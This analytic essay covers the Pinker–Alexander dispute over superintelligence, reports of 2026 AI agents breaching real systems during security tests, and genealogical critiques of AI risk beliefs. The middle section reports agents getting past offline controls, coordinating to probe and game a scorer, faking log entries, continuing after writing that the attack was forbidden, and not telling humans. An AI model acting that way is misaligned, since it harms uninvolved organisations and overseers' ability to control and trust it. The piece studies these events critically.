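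On 20 September, Alexander used X to challenge Pinker to a public debate. Six days later, Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because he considered such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and he set out his objections in the letter. Alexander soon answered them, and Pinker returned to the subject at much greater length in November.

### Pinker's argument

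Pinker complains in his letter that people who predict doom treat intelligence as "a quantity of power" that rises from animals through dull and clever people to AI, and finally to omniscience. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that such a system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Pinker had given fuller reasons in an exchange that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). He defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". Whether a basketball tactic is clever, for example, depends on whether the team is trying to win or lose, and may also depend on whether it is playing under professional or college rules. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals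 and environments. He expected engineers to build "better and better gadgets" but not a superintelligence.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the definition, because one system might do well at many goals in many environments. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, a follow-up the next month, Aaronson imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic who asks why anyone would expect a single machine to play music, keep a calendar and do difficult sums. A machine for each task was indeed hard to build, but a computer can do all three.

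### Alexander's reply

Alexander says he needs only common sense. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will pass people. He grants that progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason to put the limit just below human ability. (He adds that Pinker had doubted since 2019 that the next model would be much better.)

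Alexander also argues from psychology, Pinker's own field. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he named the common element g, for general intelligence. Pinker has defended g in print. Alexander reports that researchers have found something like it in rats, in primates and in comparisons that include birds. He sees the same pattern in AI, where the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in these skills.

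The animal studies measure different things. Simon Reader and colleagues counted how often scientists had reported behaviour such as tool use and social learning in dozens of primate species, and found that species with high counts for one behaviour tended to have high counts for the others. Evan MacLean's best-known comparison, which included birds, gave 36 species two tests of self-control, which is much narrower than intelligence. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025), a review of research on animals, people and chatbots, concludes that human intelligence doesn't differ in kind from that of many animals, apart from complex language. That supports Alexander's view, because it makes the human level look like a point in a range. But the review traces humanity's most distinctive achievements to a combination of language, invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness,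 which is not a single quantity.

Pinker and Alexander are arguing about several claims at once. Alexander mostly offers evidence that scores on different tests rise and fall together. A forecast of superintelligence also depends on the scale of intelligence extending beyond the human level, and a forecast of catastrophe depends on greater intelligence bringing power over the world.

### Scores that rise and fall together

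Alexander's main evidence about AI comes from Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They collected the scores of 77 language models on eight benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, truthfulness, several languages and short programming exercises.

They then used principal component analysis, which looks for a few numbers that can reproduce most of a large table of scores. With only two tests, each model is a dot on a graph, with one score on each axis. If the dots lie close to a sloping line, a model's position along the line is enough to estimate both its scores fairly well. The method finds the equivalent line for eight tests. Position along that line accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in the scores, and three such numbers accounted for about 97%.

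Pinker objected in 2022 that anyone can extract a component like this from any set of scores that correlate. He was right, but the size of the component still matters. If n tests have the same spread and every pair of them correlates at ρ, the share of variation that the first component accounts for is

(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

If eight tests were unrelated, a single factor would account for 1/8 of the variation in scores, or 12.5%. For it to account for 80%, as it does for the models, the correlation between tests has to be about 0.77. In people, the general factor usually accounts for about 40 to 50% of the variation across varied tests, which for eight tests means correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.45. The models' scores are therefore even more strongly correlated than people's.

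Differences in scale explain part of this, since the 77 models ranged from 1 billion to 180 billion parameters. If a school gave the same eight tests to every pupil aged five to eighteen, the older ones would do better at nearly everything, and an analysis would show a very large general factor that mostly reflected age. The amount of computation used in training has a similar effect on language models. Within each family of models, position along the line rose almost linearly with the logarithm of that amount.

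Similar training data could also produce the correlation. Most language models learn from much the same web pages, books and code, and a model that absorbs more of this material will improve at history, arithmetic and programming together, whether or not it has general intelligence. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made a similar point about people in 1916. He showed that tests would correlate in the way Spearman had found even if each drew on many small, unrelated abilities, provided that the tests shared some of them. The study can't separate these explanations because it didn't randomly assign training data to models of the same size. Some of its models had learned mainly from code, and its two smaller components do pick out mathematical and programming ability, so differences in training data probably do make the scores diverge somewhat. Ruan and colleagues also say that they didn't account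 for benchmark questions appearing in the training data.

None of this weakens Alexander's forecast much as long as companies keep training larger models on everything they can find. It matters more in subjects where the data don't exist, as the biologists say is the case for designing viruses. A common factor that comes from shared data gives no reason to expect ability in a subject that the data leave out.

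Alexander also overstates the result when he writes that one factor explains about 80% of the variance in scores on "any benchmark", from grammar to software engineering. The figure is for all eight benchmarks combined, so the factor may explain much more or much less of the variance on any one of them. None of the eight tested grammar, and short programming exercises are a small part of software engineering. Ruan and colleagues warn that such an analysis depends heavily on which models and benchmarks it includes. They used three factors instead of one in their forecasts, because three worked best in most of their experiments. They cite one earlier study in which a single factor explained 85% of the variance, and another that needed three factors to explain 82%.

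The claim that intelligence is a single quantity that can be extended upward is the one a psychologist is best placed to examine, since psychologists invented factor analysis and have argued about its meaning for more than a century. Pinker can say with authority that a general factor, g, summarises scores without showing what produces them. He compares g to horsepower, a meaningful number that doesn't explain how a car moves. But his expertise gives him no reason to deny that the scores correlate, and language models' scores plainly do.

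### Past the top of the human range

The horsepower comparison helps Pinker less than he supposes. Engineers have built engines with far more horsepower than any horse, so a quantity can keep rising even if it explains nothing. But horsepower has an advantage over g, because one horsepower is the same amount of work per second in a pony and in a rocket.

An IQ score measures how rare a performance is among people. Test designers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a score of 195 corresponds to roughly one person in eight billion. That is about the world's population, so higher scores have no human reference group. Pinker's 2022 remark that it makes no sense to ask for the IQ of GPT-3 was fair. So was his observation that programs in the 1970s could already beat anyone at some parts of an IQ test, such as remembering strings of digits, but were no use for curing cancer.

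The digit-remembering programs illustrate a problem psychologists know well. A test measures the same ability in two groups only if equally able members have the same chance of getting each question right, whichever group they belong to. People with a good memory for digits tend to have other abilities too, so digit memory is a useful sign of those abilities in people, but not in a program that only stores digits. Language models are much less lopsided than that, but finding that abilities correlate among people, and separately among language models, doesn't show that both can be measured on one scale.

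Some scales do continue past people. Chess players have ratings that depend on whom they beat, and a lead of d points means an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

At d = 700 this is about 0.98, so the stronger player should take 98% of the points. The best programs have ratings hundreds of points above any person's, although they earn them mostly against other programs. The chess scale has no human ceiling because it measures winning rather than rarity. But chess is what Pinker means by a gadget. The example shows that a scale for one ability can pass the human range, and leaves open whether a scale for all abilities can.

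The best evidence for a broader scale is a part of Ruan and colleagues' work that Alexander doesn't quote. They fitted their curves to the 47 models that had used less computing and then predicted the results of 30 that had used more. They also published predictions and later checked them against 20 newer models. The forecasts were mostly good. This directly tests whether the trend can be extended upward, but only from some language models to others, not from people to something beyond them.

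Futurists often want to forecast a date, and for that they need to know how far apart the points on the scale are, as well as their order. The Notes from the Circus essay *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* cites the claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources behind it. It also cites the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who ranked GPT-2 as a preschooler and GPT-4 as a clever high-school pupil and expected AGI by 2027 if the straight lines continued. The essay objects that nobody has shown the steps are equal, and this is a sound objection to straight lines. Suppose three models score 10, 20 and 30. Squaring the scores gives 100, 400 and 900, which keeps the order but turns the line into a curve. If only the order means anything, neither picture is more correct. Alexander's claim that "GPT-9 will be more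 intelligent than GPT-6" needs only the order, so the objection doesn't affect it. It does undermine a date for passing human ability, unless the forecaster uses something with real units, such as hours of work or money.

A rising scale need not reach the human level either. A model could go from half of human ability at some task to three quarters, then to seven eighths, and improve forever without getting there. Alexander replies that nobody has a good reason to expect that ceiling. Aaronson argues that it would be surprising if people were near the limit of what is possible, because birth canals, limited energy and the need to move about all restricted the size of the human brain, and evolution did not select for skill in algebraic number theory. Pinker largely accepts the principle. In a 2023 exchange printed in Hanania's *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, he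 says that silicon could in principle duplicate the computations we call intelligence, though he suspects that copying the brain's wiring may be impractical. Whether machines more able than people will exist is therefore an engineering question, on which psychologists have no special knowledge, though they can explain why no existing scale measures such machines.

Pinker's point about observation is stronger. Aaronson had asked him to imagine an AI that thinks like Einstein but a thousand times faster. Pinker answered that laboratories, telescopes and clinical trials would run no faster. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, two spent thinking and eight on experiments and trials. If the thinking went a thousand times faster, the drug would still take just over eight years, making the process only 1.25 times as fast. A cleverer scientist might need fewer experiments, and Pinker says that the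 quality of thought matters more than its speed, but a new drug would still have to be tested in patients.

The need for experiments limits AI more in some fields than in others. Mathematics needs no laboratory, which may be partly why AI's most spectacular results so far are proofs. Software needs only computers, so an AI that attacks networks can run its experiments in seconds. The need for experiments is therefore much more likely to prevent a sudden cure for cancer or a sudden plague than to prevent a sudden wave of network break-ins.

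### The cruise ship and the uneven machine

Alexander thinks "intelligent" is a word that can be vague about close cases but clear about extreme ones. He illustrates this with a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues. "On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines" argues that machines can never be larger than people because size isn't one thing. Some people are tall and thin and others short and fat, and a snake can be very long but only a few inches high. A cruise ship is still bigger than a person, even though comparisons like these can be unclear.

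The parody refutes the claim that a quality with several dimensions can't rank things at all. It works because the ship is longer, wider, taller and heavier than the person, so it is larger however much importance we give to each dimension. GPT-6 compares to GPT-2 in much the same way.

Today's models don't yet surpass people in every ability. In an invented example, a typical professional scores 100 on both mathematics and running a long project, while a model scores 300 and 40. If the two abilities count equally, the model averages 170, well above the professional's 100. If mathematics counts for only a tenth, the model scores 0.1 × 300 + 0.9 × 40 = 66, which is below the professional. Which of them is more intelligent then depends on the job, as it should under Pinker's definition.

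AI was still uneven in this way in 2026. Alexander, who has reason to minimise this unevenness, granted in his reply that AI was better than people at many things and worse at others, a pattern he and others call "spikiness". In the same letter he noted that an OpenAI model had just solved Navier–Stokes. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, but even then a mathematician guided the model's approach. Reliability is uneven too, since a model fails about half the tasks at its METR time horizon.

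A high general factor is compatible with all this, since it describes the differences between weak and strong models. Among the few strongest models, which have all had enormous amounts of training, less of the difference is general and more comes from what each company chose to train for.

Alexander answers that if every ability keeps improving, the weak ones will eventually pass people too. That would follow if no ability had a ceiling below the human level. That seems likely for abilities that companies can grade automatically and train for, and less certain for those where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good. Unevenness also isn't reassuring in the meantime, because a model that excels at breaking into computers and is bad at judging when to stop might be more dangerous than one equally good at both.

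### From ability to power

Alexander and his co-authors end one version of *AI 2027* with a superintelligence that kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* by quoting that ending, and notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. To get from high scores to this ending, an argument must also show that intelligence leads to power and that power leads to the wish to use it against us.

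In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across many domains. A friend asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. If intelligence means getting what you want, the claim that more of it brings power is true by definition and uninformative. If it means skill with abstract ideas, the claim could be false, and it looks doubtful because physicists don't run the world. Dwarkesh thinks power comes mostly from authority and trust, which persuade large numbers of people to cooperate. He expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and doesn't expect a single AI to outwit us.

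Some replies to him are fair. Nobody with an IQ of 70 is likely to become president, so intelligence may be necessary for power without being enough. A single AI can also copy itself and share what it learns, so it may be able to form a large organisation by itself. Political scientists, economists and historians know most about how intelligence leads to power, so Pinker is not much better placed than Alexander to judge the question.

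The remaining step is about motives, and here Pinker, as an evolutionary psychologist, is well qualified to object. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he argued that being clever and wanting to dominate are different things, which go together in people because natural selection is a competition. In 2022 he called it a "questionable" extrapolation to imagine that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination".

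Most careful futurists agree with Pinker, however. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, which is nearly Pinker's view that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent. But Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. If intelligence doesn't bring any particular goals, it doesn't bring kind ones, and a system can reach nearly any goal more easily if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off. The AI in the passage that Pinker quotes has no lust for anything, and kills people because it finds them "too much of an impediment" to building its factories.

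So his objection works against the fear of a robot that wants to rule, but not against the fear of one that is indifferent to us. To answer the second fear, he would have to show that developers can reliably give a system the goals they intend, or at least goals that stop well short of such harm. He thinks that designers install the goals from outside, as they do with a dishwasher. But people don't write a language model's goals into it line by line. Training strengthens whatever earned a reward, and the designers find out afterwards what goals the model has. We can't learn what those goals will be from studying human evolution, and the best evidence available is how the models behave.

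## Whether AI agents "went rogue" in 2026: a dispute over words and evidence

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Companies run these tests before releasing a model to measure how well it can attack software, and none of the three intended its agents to attack real targets. Commentators variously called much the same events an escape, a rebellion or a badly run test, and drew very different conclusions about the danger. The incidents are therefore a good case for examining whether the way people describe an event affects what they conclude from it.

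### What the records show

The largest incident began in early July, when OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of 898 puzzles called ExploitGym. Each agent, a running copy of a model, had to break into a practice program through one particular flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the puzzles, and many of the puzzles were probably impossible. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around both restrictions and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

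OpenAI also let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, study the records on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had found a way to produce the right answers within hours but had concluded that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. The scorer would have accepted these answers, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

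These findings have limits. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could examine and redacted some details. The investigators also had too much text to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They found that its analysis was often written from the point of view of the agents it was studying.

Anthropic's incidents were smaller, and each run involved a single agent. On 30 July it reported three in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and in September it added a fourth. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests had internet access by mistake.

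Three outside commentators read the events differently. Salvaggio (2026), in *Models Don't Go Rogue*, blames the people who set up OpenAI's test. Jerry Kaplan, the AI entrepreneur who compared extinction by AI to an alien landing, told Mounk that the test showed "incompetence and negligence". Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, criticises the sceptics in The Nation, a left-wing American magazine.

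| Account | Main cause | Main worry |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Models that cheat and rarely give up, with too little monitoring | Agents can now get round technical controls |
| METR | Impossible tasks and a shared channel for finding ways to cheat | Agents joined an attack they had described as out of bounds |
| Anthropic (September) | Biased reasoning and recklessness | Newer models still do it, though less often |
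| Salvaggio | OpenAI's decisions about the test | People blame the system and avoid responsibility |
| Kaplan | A badly designed and badly run test | Companies release products without proper checks |
| Futrelle | Persistent agents that cooperate and ignore ethics | More incidents will follow without strict regulation |

Futrelle argues that the known cases are a small part of the total, comparing the disclosures to cockroaches because anyone who sees one probably has an infestation. Some evidence supports him. Anthropic found its cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had also entered a German wiki and a software repository. But when Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records, it found no further cases as serious as its four.

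### "Escaped"

Saying that AI agents broke out implies that they wanted to get out and, like an escaped prisoner, deserve most of the blame. Kaplan says it is "completely false" that the OpenAI agents broke out, and Salvaggio writes that OpenAI left a door open, which would shift some of the blame to the company.

That description is fair for the Anthropic cases, where there was no barrier to get past. It fits OpenAI's case badly, because the agents there got past the restrictions by using previously unknown flaws. Anthropic drew this contrast itself. Salvaggio's own account includes the agents' use of these flaws, so Bender and colleagues go too far when they recommend his essay as dispelling the idea that the models "escaped containment".

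"Escaped" also suggests that the agents were beyond anyone's reach, but they were still running inside OpenAI's tests, and the company began stopping them on 19 July. The best evidence for a stronger kind of escape is a Reuters report, quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, that an agent left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to get free of OpenAI's constraints. The report relies on anonymous sources, and Reuters couldn't establish a link to the Hugging Face attack.

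A neutral description would be that OpenAI's agents got round controls meant to keep them offline, while Anthropic's used a connection the testers didn't know about.

### "Misconfiguration"

If the cause was a misconfiguration, an engineer made a mistake and the model did nothing wrong. This was roughly Anthropic's position in July, when it called its incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. (The harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) Its main evidence was that the models kept writing, in their reasoning before they acted, that everything around them was simulated.

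In September Anthropic withdrew this judgment and said it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements. Its researchers had restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying case, from points partway through the incident and edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same evidence without the earlier steps were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real.

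Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Anthropic found no concealment, coordination between agents or goals beyond the assigned task in any of the four cases.

In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Cal Newport points out that a model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect the process that produced its answer. He uses this against people who find plotting in the records of OpenAI's agents, but it also applies to Anthropic's mistake in July, which was to trust reasoning that sounded innocent. Rerunning the model with altered evidence is a better method because it tests what the model does. METR couldn't do this with the main OpenAI model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

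The faulty setup was still a cause, and Anthropic thinks that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions. According to TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?*, the explanation given so far for Meta's incident is the same as in Anthropic's first account. It would be unwise to treat that as the whole explanation until somebody has examined what the model did.

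Stated neutrally, the testers left a connection open by mistake, and the models attacked real systems despite signs that they were real.

### "Rogue"

Fortune's *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (2026) appeared the day after OpenAI's disclosure. Scientific American noted that "rogue" suggests rebellion or malice, and quoted the computer scientist Alan Woodward: "Was this really running amok? No." Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* advises journalists on how to avoid making machines sound human.

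The records support the critics on the question of malice. METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when recruitment peaked, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer. They were trying to get a passing grade, not to harm Hugging Face.

But the agents did break their instructions, which allowed only one way of solving each puzzle, and many wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search found at most six agents that considered telling a human, and none did.

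Salvaggio holds OpenAI responsible because it had switched off safeguards and set tasks with no solution. Gates Cambridge's *Scholar’s thoughts on Hugging Face widely cited* (2026) quotes his conclusion: "That is not rogue AI, it's human decision-making". OpenAI's own account supports this view. One of its teams had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related problem in July didn't understand what this meant. OpenAI also hadn't run its monitors on these tests, and says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In later tests, using ChatGPT's settings could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

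Salvaggio's account of the model is less accurate. He writes that OpenAI turned off all of its safety mechanisms, but METR understood that the main model was not a "helpful-only" version, the kind that companies train to comply with almost anything. OpenAI redacted some details of the training, so outsiders can't tell how much safety training the model had received. He also leaves out the agents that refused. Some copies of the same model, in the same test, read the messages and wrote that joining would be unethical. Others took part in the attack but vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. The test alone doesn't easily explain why copies in the same position behaved differently.

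Salvaggio would call the model "off leash" rather than rogue. This is also a metaphor, and it isn't reassuring, since people leash a dog when they aren't sure what it will do. It implies that the model's owner is responsible for any harm, but other people will still want to know how the model is likely to behave.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) offers another alternative, the sociologist Charles Perrow's term "normal accident." Perrow argued that in complex, tightly connected systems, small failures will sometimes combine into a disaster that nobody foresaw. His idea fits the missed warnings and absent monitors well, but it explains little about why agents carried on after writing that they shouldn't.

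The agents broke the rules of a test to get a better score, and the company wasn't monitoring them closely enough to notice.

### "Swarm"

The word "swarm" suggests many separate creatures with a common purpose. Salvaggio objects that the 1,200 agents were "one model, run 1,200 times", and Kaplan that they were one program doing many tasks at once. This correction is useful and nearly right, since about 95% of the agents were copies of a single model and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Salvaggio had already proposed a different metaphor for groups of agents, which Making Science Public's *Stochastic flock* (2026) traces to "stochastic parrots", a description of language models as systems that string words together by probability.

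He adds that a thousand copies can give a thousand chances to catch a mistake, or they can all make the same one. METR's figures suggest that the agents made the same mistake here. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it.

Kaplan is wrong to call it ridiculous to say that the agents collaborated. Copies of one program can cooperate if they have different information and can exchange it, as employees with the same training do. The agents divided up the work, set up mailboxes and asked each other for approval. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that the others could learn about the scorer. METR thinks they achieved some results that a single agent probably couldn't have, even with much more time.

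The agents also got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause and sometimes impersonated one another by accident. They used the words "swarm" and "collective", so Futrelle's "self-described" is accurate, but a model trained on human writing would know those words from stories and news reports. He is less accurate when he writes that they planned a "cover-up". METR found that about 7% of the records contained entries that agents had faked, all of which appear to have been small trials. The agents' reasoning behind these entries was about deceiving the scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they were hiding anything from people. Its investigators warn that they might have missed better-hidden attempts.

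What the records show is that about 1,200 copies of two models, which should have worked separately, exchanged messages and shared out work.

### What is left when the words are gone

The events are still alarming when described literally. Hundreds of agents attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task, after many of them had written that this was out of bounds. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, 11 days after the agents began exchanging messages. None of the critics' corrections changes these facts.

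More than one model behaved this way. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in about 30%, but only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so it is hard to say what they would do with a real target.

The literal version of the claim doesn't show that the agents wanted power or would harm people to get it. Futrelle quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, who wrote in a personal capacity that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she also calls the attack a major warning shot and perhaps the last. Her argument also depends on later agents pursuing larger aims and hiding them better. The records can't establish this, because the investigation didn't cover whether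 the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The security expert Bruce Schneier avoids both mistakes. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, he calls the incident a major security failure that OpenAI turned into a publicity opportunity, but still says that "the implications are real". He compares the models to genies, which do what people ask in ways they didn't expect or want. The metaphor survives the removal test fairly well, because its literal meaning is that a model can pursue a permitted goal by forbidden means, and the records show this happening.

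Salvaggio was still disputing the "rogue" story in late November, on Tech Won't Save Us' *Don't Fear the "Rogue" AI* (2026). He and Kaplan were entitled to an answer about who set up the test and who was watching it, and anyone can ask that without training a model. But the evidence on whether the agents had noticed that they were breaking the rules was in OpenAI's records, and outsiders learned what was in them because the company chose to let investigators in.

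## Whether the origins and funding of a belief count against it

Many critics of AI futurism explain where it came from and say little about the evidence for it. They trace hopes and fears about superintelligence to religious prophecy, science fiction, eugenics or company marketing. This becomes a genealogical argument when the critic concludes that the belief deserves less trust because of its origin or whom it serves. Defenders of AI futurism often reply that this is the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its source.

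A belief's origin can lower its credibility, but only if the process that produced the belief would have produced it whether or not it was true, and if no independent evidence supports it. For example, a clock that stopped at three o'clock shows three whatever the time is, so anyone who learns that it has stopped should ignore it rather than conclude that it isn't three. If a church bell has just struck three times, it doesn't matter that the clock is broken.

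Most processes that produce beliefs are only partly like the stopped clock. Suppose a movement has a 60% chance of warning of a disaster if one is coming and a 40% chance if not. Its warning multiplies the odds of disaster by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so someone who had put the chance at 10% should raise it to about 14%. If both chances were 60%, the warning would be no evidence and the estimate should stay at 10%. Even a completely successful genealogical argument can therefore only cancel the warning's effect, and can't justify an estimate below 10%.

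### Eugenics and TESCREAL

Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL while writing a paper with Timnit Gebru, which they published in 2024. It stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle. Transhumanists want to use technology to turn people into superior "posthumans". Extropians organised the transhumanist movement around 1990, singularitarians expect technology to advance beyond human comprehension, and cosmists hope that people will merge with machines. Rationalists, who gathered around Eliezer Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, try to reason better. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can, often by calculation, and longtermism grew out of their movement.

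The link to eugenics runs through transhumanism. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. In the first, followers of Francis Galton tried to control who had children. In the second, from the 1990s, genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation. Torres also points out that Bostrom's list of possible existential risks includes less intelligent people having more children than intelligent ones. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses this history to argue that the AI safety community has deep ties to eugenics.

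DAIR, Gebru's research institute, claims on its page about the paper *The TESCREAL Bundle* that eugenics lies behind "the normative framework that motivates much of" the goal of building AGI. This is mainly a claim about why people want AGI, and a goal can't be true or false. If the history is right, it is a good reason to ask who would benefit from AGI, but it doesn't show whether engineers can build AGI or whether AGI would kill us.

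The history also doesn't explain the forecasts of extinction very well. Torres includes in the bundle both Yudkowsky, who thinks AI built under anything like present conditions would kill everyone, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks the risk is very low. If one tradition produces both answers, it can't be why Yudkowsky gives the alarming one. It might explain their shared belief that AI will soon transform the world, but what the models can now do is independent evidence for that belief.

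One factual belief in the dispute does have roots in Galton's circle, since Spearman drew on Galton's work when he proposed g, a general factor of intelligence. But researchers who detest eugenics can check for themselves whether scores on different mental tests correlate, and the scores do correlate.

The bundle's membership is also vague. Torres first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the ideologies, and later as anyone "linked to more than one" of them. The looser definition includes Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose beliefs differ a good deal from those of an effective altruist working on pandemics.

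James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh attacked the TESCREAL concept in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" (2023). They think that it lumps together complicated movements and imagines a Silicon Valley cabal promoting them, and they want the political left to have a futurism of its own. They made the case again on a podcast, Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times?* (2025). They are right that the label makes careless argument easy, but "conspiracy theory" is unfair, both because the overlaps are public (Yudkowsky and Bostrom, for example, both took part in the early Extropian movement) and because calling an argument a conspiracy theory is another way of dismissing it by its type.

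In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan grants that the TESCREAL concept helps outsiders notice assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share but don't state. Brennan's main objection is that the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists is about facts. Someone who thinks AI might cause extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change, whatever their philosophy.

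This is right for large probabilities. At Hubinger's 10%, the expected number of deaths among people now alive is 0.1 × 8 billion = 800 million, which anyone would call an emergency. At one in a trillion, it is less than a hundredth of a death, and only someone who counts the enormous number of people who might live in the future could call it urgent. So the critique of longtermism applies to people who act on tiny probabilities, but not to Hubinger.

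*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reverses the genealogists' order. It first disputes the argument that AI systems will seek power, then observes that if the leading arguments for AI risk fail, the case for longtermism may weaken too. That seems the better order, because it examines the argument before drawing any conclusion about the philosophy. Gebru and Torres also have an objection that doesn't depend on history, so even a forecaster who knows nothing about Huxley has to answer it. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, they argue that engineers can't properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety.

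### Prophecy and science fiction

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, traced beliefs about AI to religion long before ChatGPT. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism in popular books about robotics and AI: alienation in this world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the expectation of a purified body in which to live there. His main examples were the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to upload their minds into machines. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add that both men predict a technological paradise on Earth followed by the end of biological life, much as Christ reigns for a thousand years before the final destruction in the Book of Revelation.

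A resemblance doesn't show what caused the belief, but Geraci also makes the causal claim. He writes in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that such beliefs "are the result of" widespread Jewish and Christian ideas about the apocalypse. The evidence for this is mixed. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers from Asia gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving within 30 years, while those from North America gave it an even chance within 74 years. If a biblical inheritance made people expect powerful machines soon, the opposite result would be more likely. But continents are a crude guide to religion, and the survey asked about machines' abilities, not about uploading minds.

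Geraci argues in *Engineering Prophecies* that the religious parallel should make us doubt Kurzweil's and Moravec's forecasts, because no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. He then concedes that, unlike the prophets, they can measure technological progress. He objects to their graphs because exponential growth runs into economic and physical limits, and this objection would be just as strong without the religious parallel.

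In *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot (2026) makes the same inference for policy, without the concession. Thelot lists six stages of an apocalyptic story: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to everyone's survival, a rescue and a utopia. Warnings about AI fit this template, so Thelot concludes that they mainly reveal ancient anxieties and that policymakers needn't worry much about them. But Thelot's example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last moment. Asteroids do hit the Earth, and in 2022 NASA deliberately changed the orbit of a small one for practice. Since the template fits real dangers as well as imaginary ones, it can't be used to tell them apart.

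Thelot also mentions a list of more than 200 failed predictions of the end of the world. This is better evidence, because it shows that people predict doom even when none is coming, just as a stopped clock shows the same time whatever the hour. It is a good reason to ignore a prediction of doom that comes without an argument. But only survivors can compile such a list, so every prediction on it would have failed however dangerous the world was.

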